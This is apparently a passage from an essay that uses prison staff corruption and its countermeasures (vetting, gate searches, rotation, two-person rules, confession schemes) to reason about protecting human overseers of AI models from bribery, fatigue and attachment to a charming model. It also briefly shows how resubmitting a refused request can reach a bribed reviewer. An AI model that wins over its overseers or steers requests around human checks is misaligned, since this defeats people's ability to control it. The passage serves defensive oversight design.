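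A worked example shows how large this problem can be. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 staff, ten of whom will defect. It gives them all a test that catches 80 per cent of future defectors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future defectors | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Only 8 of the 508 or so people flagged, or 1.6 per cent, will defect, even though the test sounds accurate. A flagged employee is still about 16 times as likely to defect as the average one, which might justify a closer look. But an employer who dismissed everyone flagged would lose more than 60 honest people for each defector.

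Baweja and colleagues recommend starting with the riskiest posts and using the results to choose a smaller group for fuller evaluation. In the example, a second test that was equally accurate and independent of the first would leave about 31 people flagged, of whom about six would defect. That is one in five, compared with one in 60 after the first test alone, but the two tests together would miss nearly four of the ten defectors. The tests probably wouldn't be independent either, since someone who can fool one psychologist may well fool another.

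Baweja and colleagues cite research in which 24 to 50 per cent of job applicants deliberately distorted their answers to look like better candidates. Some tests have built-in scales that detect this. Another procedure relies on a clinician's judgement instead of the applicant's answers, but it takes at least three hours per person. Assessing 10,000 people this way would occupy more than 15 clinicians full-time for a year.

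Screening can also create some of the problems it is meant to detect. It may damage morale, and staff who fear losing their jobs over a diagnosis may avoid treatment. They would then have the kind of problem that Cressey's embezzlers felt unable to share.

Screening applicants also can't detect intentions they form later. Most of the offenders who took Defense Department material apparently had no plan to take anything when they joined, so even a perfect test of their intentions when they applied would have cleared them. Baweja and colleagues therefore recommend reassessing employees when a colleague or supervisor reports a concern. The Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear site, examines employees psychologically every year, but few employers could afford that or persuade their staff to accept it.

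An AI company would have fewer people to screen, but it would face the same problem with false positives. With 100 overseers and the same base rate, the test would flag about five people, and the odds are more than ten to one that all five would be innocent. Vetting is probably better used to check plain facts, such as whether an overseer has an undisclosed second employer or a financial interest in a rival. The company can limit these checks to people who could release a model or keep a dangerous one running.

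### Searches at the prison gate

Searching staff raises the chance of catching a smuggler. It can also protect an officer whom a prisoner is pressuring, because the officer can say he would never get the package past the gate. England and Wales tried this on a large scale through the £100 million Security Investment Programme, which the government announced in 2019. The programme gave 42 men's prisons a full set of metal-detecting archways, handheld detectors, drug dogs and extra staff to search everyone who came in. It also paid for X-ray body scanners at 74 prisons, but those were for scanning prisoners.

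In *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study*, Ramzan, Harries and colleagues (2024) could not estimate how much difference the programme made. The government had rolled it out across the closed men's prisons too fast to pilot it, which left no similar prisons for comparison. There was also no consistent count of smuggled goods, and the rollout coincided with the pandemic, when fewer people were entering prisons. Ramzan and colleagues thought the pandemic had probably done more than the programme to reduce smuggling through the gate and reception.

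The firmest numbers are for the scanners. By March 2024 staff had scanned prisoners almost 520,000 times, and about one in ten scans appeared to show a hidden object. Some of these were false alarms, and staff scanned some prisoners more than once. The evidence on searches of staff is mainly people's accounts. Kerr, Sharrock and colleagues (2024), in *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report*, spoke to 183 staff and prisoners at 12 prisons and surveyed 530 volunteers at 20. Some staff said that the gate searches stopped and deterred smuggling when a prison used them consistently.

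Many prisons didn't use the new measures consistently. Some used them all the time and others never, according to the prisons' own figures. Governors who were short of staff moved the people hired for searching to other work. By March 2023, 42 per cent of the support staff who typically run the gate had been in the job for less than two years, so many of those trained on the equipment had probably left. Staff told Kerr and colleagues that smugglers might be able to predict when searches at the gate would be lax, and that a corrupt colleague could be working there.

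Rank was another difficulty. Gate staff belong to the lowest operational grade, and one described some officers' attitude as "You're band two, you're not looking through my bag". An AI company that asks a junior reviewer to halt a senior researcher's experiment should expect a similar attitude, and the reviewer will need a manager who backs her up. Gate staff also left because they found it hard to bear long periods with nothing to do. People who wait for rare alarms about an AI system may leave for the same reason, or they may stay but no longer pay attention.

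The strongest objection to searching staff is that visible distrust causes resentment, and a resentful officer may feel he owes the prison less. Frow-Jones warns that searches can make staff feel their employer doesn't trust them and can deepen existing divisions. Kerr and colleagues found some support for this, but they also heard that searches had improved morale by reassuring staff that their colleagues were being checked. One person said of a rule that applied to new and long-serving staff alike, "There was a backlash, but it brings everyone into line," which suggests that people resent a search less when nobody is exempt. But no one measured resentment before and after the searches began, so the net effect is unknown.

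The searches didn't end corruption. The prison service's intelligence analysts told Ramzan and colleagues that staff were still smuggling, and hiding things in much the same ways as before. Gate searches also wouldn't have stopped Harris from warning Doyle about a cell search.

### Checking an overseer's decisions

A human overseer of AI is likely to do the most harm by wrongly approving something or by staying silent, so the nearest equivalent of a bag search is for a colleague to recheck a sample of her decisions. Suppose she wrongly approves 20 requests in a year. If the colleague rechecks a random 2 per cent of all her approvals, the chance that he catches at least one of the 20 is about one in three (1 − 0.98²⁰). If he rechecks 10 per cent, the chance is 88 per cent. These figures hold only if he recognises a bad approval when he sees one and she can't choose which decisions he rechecks.

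A company could also plant harmless test cases, as Anthropic did when it slipped a dangerous command into its testers' sessions. Such tests are especially useful for catching failures to act, which otherwise leave little trace. A failed test gives a manager a reason to ask questions early, but it can't by itself show whether the overseer is tired or disloyal. A disloyal overseer might also pass every test and ignore only the alarm that mattered to her.

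Random checks take up skilled people's time and can feel like spying. The evidence from the prison gate suggests that the checks should include executives. A company should also avoid using the same records to rank overseers by speed, or it will teach them to approve things quickly.

### Rotation

Rotating staff interrupts their relationships with the people they oversee. Favours between a guard and a prisoner are worth more when both expect to meet again, and Gene Palmer had years to get used to trading them at Clinton. Germany's federal government rotates staff in posts it considers prone to corruption. Klaus Abbink tested staff rotation in a laboratory game in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004).

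In Abbink's game, one player could offer money to another, who played a public official. The official could accept or refuse, and then chose between two options, one of which helped the briber at other people's expense. An official who took the money did not have to help the briber. Some pairs played together throughout, while in the rotation version players got new partners every round. Rotation significantly reduced both the size of the bribes and the number of harmful decisions. This makes sense, because a briber who will never meet the official again has less reason to trust him, and the official can expect no later bribes from that briber.

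But Abbink's players changed partners after every decision, while a real official might change posts every few years. Rotation also doesn't remove gratitude. The students in Malmendier and Schmidt's Munich experiment had changing, anonymous partners too, and they still tended to choose the product of whoever had just given them a gift.

Rotating prison officers has a serious drawback. An officer who has known a wing for years can tell when a quiet prisoner is in danger or a noisy one is only showing off. His replacement lacks that knowledge, and inexperienced officers are easier to manipulate. Moving Harris to another wing would make him less useful to Doyle, but Doyle would still know about the parcel.

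Rotating human overseers among copies of the same AI model would probably do little to stop them from becoming attached, since each copy may be just as charming. Rotation could do more to prevent bribery by humans. If a company assigns each request at random to one of ten reviewers, an outsider who has bribed one reviewer has only a 10 per cent chance that a given request will go to that reviewer.

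That protection disappears if somebody can resubmit the request until it reaches her. In 22 attempts, the request has about a 90 per cent chance of reaching her at least once. A refused request should therefore go back to the person who refused it, or carry a record of the refusal that the next reviewer can't miss.

### Two-person rules

A two-person rule, like those used for large payments and nuclear weapons, stops a single defector from letting something through. It doesn't depend on anyone guessing which employee is disloyal, but it can fail if the two people collude. In the Software Engineering Institute's collection of about 1,100 malicious insiders, 11.5 per cent had colluded with another insider. But many of the others may have worked alone only because they didn't need anybody else, and some of them would probably have looked for a partner if their employers had required two approvals.

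A company should require two people to approve the release of something dangerous but let either of them halt it. Suppose each overseer independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If a model can go ahead only when both approve, something dangerous gets through only if both fail, which has a one in 10,000 chance. If both must agree to stop the model, a failure by either one blocks the stop, and the chance of that is about 2 per cent. Letting one person halt the model means that an overseer with a grievance, or merely a nervous one, can interrupt valuable work, but an interruption is usually easier to repair than a dangerous release.

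Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera against a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, though these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm. The rule doesn't cover an engineer who approves an AI agent's commands.

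Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. With either date, it is too early to know how well the rules work in practice.

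*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) gives some reason to doubt that adding a second overseer helps. It compared people working alone on a simulated flying task with crews of two. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the computer had failed to point out, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the contradicted instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Such training may therefore help an overseer resist bad advice from an AI without helping her notice what it has left out.

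Article 14's rule could be more effective than those crews were, because it requires each person to check the match separately rather than share the job. In an AI company, this would mean hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second until both had recorded one. It would also help to give them different evidence, such as the model's explanation for one and only the logs for the other, so that a persuasive explanation could mislead only one of them. Two careful reviews take at least twice as much work as one, so a company can require them only for a small number of serious decisions.

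### Support

Searches and two-person rules are meant to stop employees who may want to defect. Support starts earlier, by addressing grievances, isolation and problems that people feel unable to share. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016), from the Software Engineering Institute, argues that employers rely too heavily on restricting, watching and punishing staff, and should also give them reasons to act in the organisation's interest. It emphasises engagement in the job, connection with colleagues and, above all, the feeling that the organisation supports its people.

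Their small exploratory survey of organisations linked stronger support to less misbehaviour by insiders. The link could run either way, because an employer that has just caught a thief may become less trusting and less kind. The result fits Boateng and Hsieh's finding that officers in Ghana who felt fairly treated received fewer complaints, though that study had the same weakness.

Frow-Jones argues that different offenders call for different remedies. Gate searches target predatory officers, who want money. A disillusioned officer needs better pay, a career worth staying for and a manager with time to visit the wing. An officer who crosses a boundary by accident needs to understand the rule and the reason for it. For example, some staff thought the ban on touching prisoners should have an exception for friendly greetings. Frow-Jones thinks managers should explain that a prisoner may feel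 insulted when one officer gives him a high five and the next refuses.

Frow-Jones's recommendations include longer training and more support for managers, some of whom are too overworked to support others. These recommendations are reasonable inferences from interviews and a small survey, but nobody has tested them as a package. She mentions a study in which Norwegian prison officers, who get more training and higher pay than American ones, reported less stress and better relationships with prisoners. But she could find no research on how often Norwegian staff break the rules, so the comparison can't show that better conditions make officers more honest.

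The Security Investment Programme tried more direct support. When a prison had information that an employee might be vulnerable to corruption, a regional manager from outside the prison could meet them to discuss the behaviour and offer help. Some staff at first felt that the meeting questioned their integrity, but Kerr and colleagues heard that people generally received it well because it wasn't punitive. Using an outside manager also helped because the employee didn't have to face that person on the next shift.

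A meeting depended on a colleague noticing something and reporting it. Some staff thought that by then the person was often already corrupt, and that the meeting served mainly to show a court that the prison had tried. Only 23 per cent of the staff who answered the question knew what these meetings were. Regional managers were also supposed to see new staff individually between six weeks and three months after they started, but senior staff said this didn't happen consistently. That is a better time to catch a small problem.

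An AI company could hold similar conversations with everyone who works closely with a model, so that an invitation wouldn't imply suspicion. Someone outside the overseer's chain of command could ask whether she had come to rely on the model for companionship, disagreed with a safety rule or felt pressure to approve things. At a few hours a year per person, these conversations would cost less than most security measures. But overseers may give bland answers if they think the notes will reach the person who decides their promotion.

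### Admitting a small breach before it becomes leverage

Doyle had leverage over Harris only while Harris wanted to keep the parcel secret. If Harris had told the governor, Doyle would have had nothing to threaten him with, and the prison would have learned that Doyle was asking officers for favours. Early disclosure is therefore one of the few safeguards that can undo a compromise.

Whether Harris confesses depends largely on what he expects to lose by it. Suppose, as before, that he sees a 40 per cent chance that the prison will eventually discover the parcel, and that losing his job would cost him £120,000. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of £48,000. If confessing also means dismissal, he does better to keep quiet. If it means a written warning and a move to another wing, which he minds about as much as losing £5,000, he does much better to confess.

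The same calculation shows the danger of being too lenient. An officer who knows he can confess later and receive a light punishment has less to fear from doing the first favour. An employer can limit this risk by offering reduced penalties only once, only for small breaches, and only to people who come forward before anyone starts to investigate them. The employer can't promise that the police will ignore a crime.

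Aviation has long had a scheme of this kind. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, and a pilot who reports a mistake to it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. The same rules would have protected Harris on the Wednesday when he was too tired to open the parcels, if tiredness counts as an honest lapse, but not on the Friday when he passed one on purpose. A scheme meant to stop prisoners gaining leverage would have to go slightly further and cover a first deliberate favour, since that is the breach a prisoner can use.

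Prison staff in England and Wales already hear in their corruption training that people in difficulty will get support, but several of those Frow-Jones surveyed or interviewed didn't believe it. One called the counter-corruption team "unapproachable". Another, John, said that if he had once sent out a prisoner's letter without the usual checks, he would have been reluctant to tell his manager for fear of being judged. This suggests that even a trivial mistake can be enough to keep someone quiet.

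Frow-Jones recommends regular meetings, perhaps weekly, in which staff and managers can discuss mistakes and learn from them. A manager could begin by admitting one of his own. She also recommends an external body to investigate serious wrongdoing that the police don't handle, and nearly all her interviewees liked the idea. Staff who distrust their managers might find an outside investigator more credible, but the investigator would know less about the prison. In Kerr and colleagues' survey, 39 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence that the service would keep their identity secret if they reported corruption, so an external body won't be enough unless it keeps the identities of those who report to it secret.

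A useful scheme for AI overseers would let them withdraw an approval. An engineer who realises in the evening that she approved 40 commands without reading them could flag them for another check, and the company would treat this as maintenance rather than misconduct. The company could then find any bad command before it did more harm. Overseers could use the same channel to report a job offer from an outsider, or to admit that they would find it hard to shut down a particular model. The company would have to move an overseer who admitted this to other work without loss of pay or status, or others would not use the channel.

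### What AI developers say about their own staff

The leading developers have published more about controlling their models than about the people who control them, but some documents cover staff. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that it required two people to authorise access to model weights. This guards against a lone thief and an overseer who has been bribed or threatened.

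The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* limited that protection. The security standard then in force was meant to handle "basic" insider risk, which the company defined as risk from people without access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded insiders who had such access or could request it, though they are the ones who most resemble a prison officer with keys. Anthropic was open about this exclusion, and stopping a determined expert with legitimate access is very hard.

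The same version of the policy promised staff a way to report violations anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy, with protection from retaliation. Complaints about that executive could go to the board, which is sensible because a reporting channel is useless to someone whose concern is about the person who receives the reports.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews releases. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a powerful model's safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. A researcher who wanted to hide an awkward result would have to deceive several people, but the group can't overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead with a release. The framework also lets any employee raise concerns about violations under a separate company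 policy. How much staff trust that channel may depend on how they interpret the dismissal of the three safety researchers in October 2026, whichever account of it is right.

OpenAI sends serious alarms to three teams and expects them to pause the model if in doubt. This is still the best published example of a safeguard for everyday oversight that doesn't rely on one person.

The documents that describe these four arrangements report no results for them. They don't include how often a second person refused a request for access, how many concerns staff raised, or what became of those concerns. They also include no plan for rotating overseers or for noticing when one has become attached to a model. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of who checks whom would help a thief. But a company could publish how often its own staff catch planted test cases without naming anyone or revealing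 how the tests work. Anthropic has already published that figure for the testers it hired.
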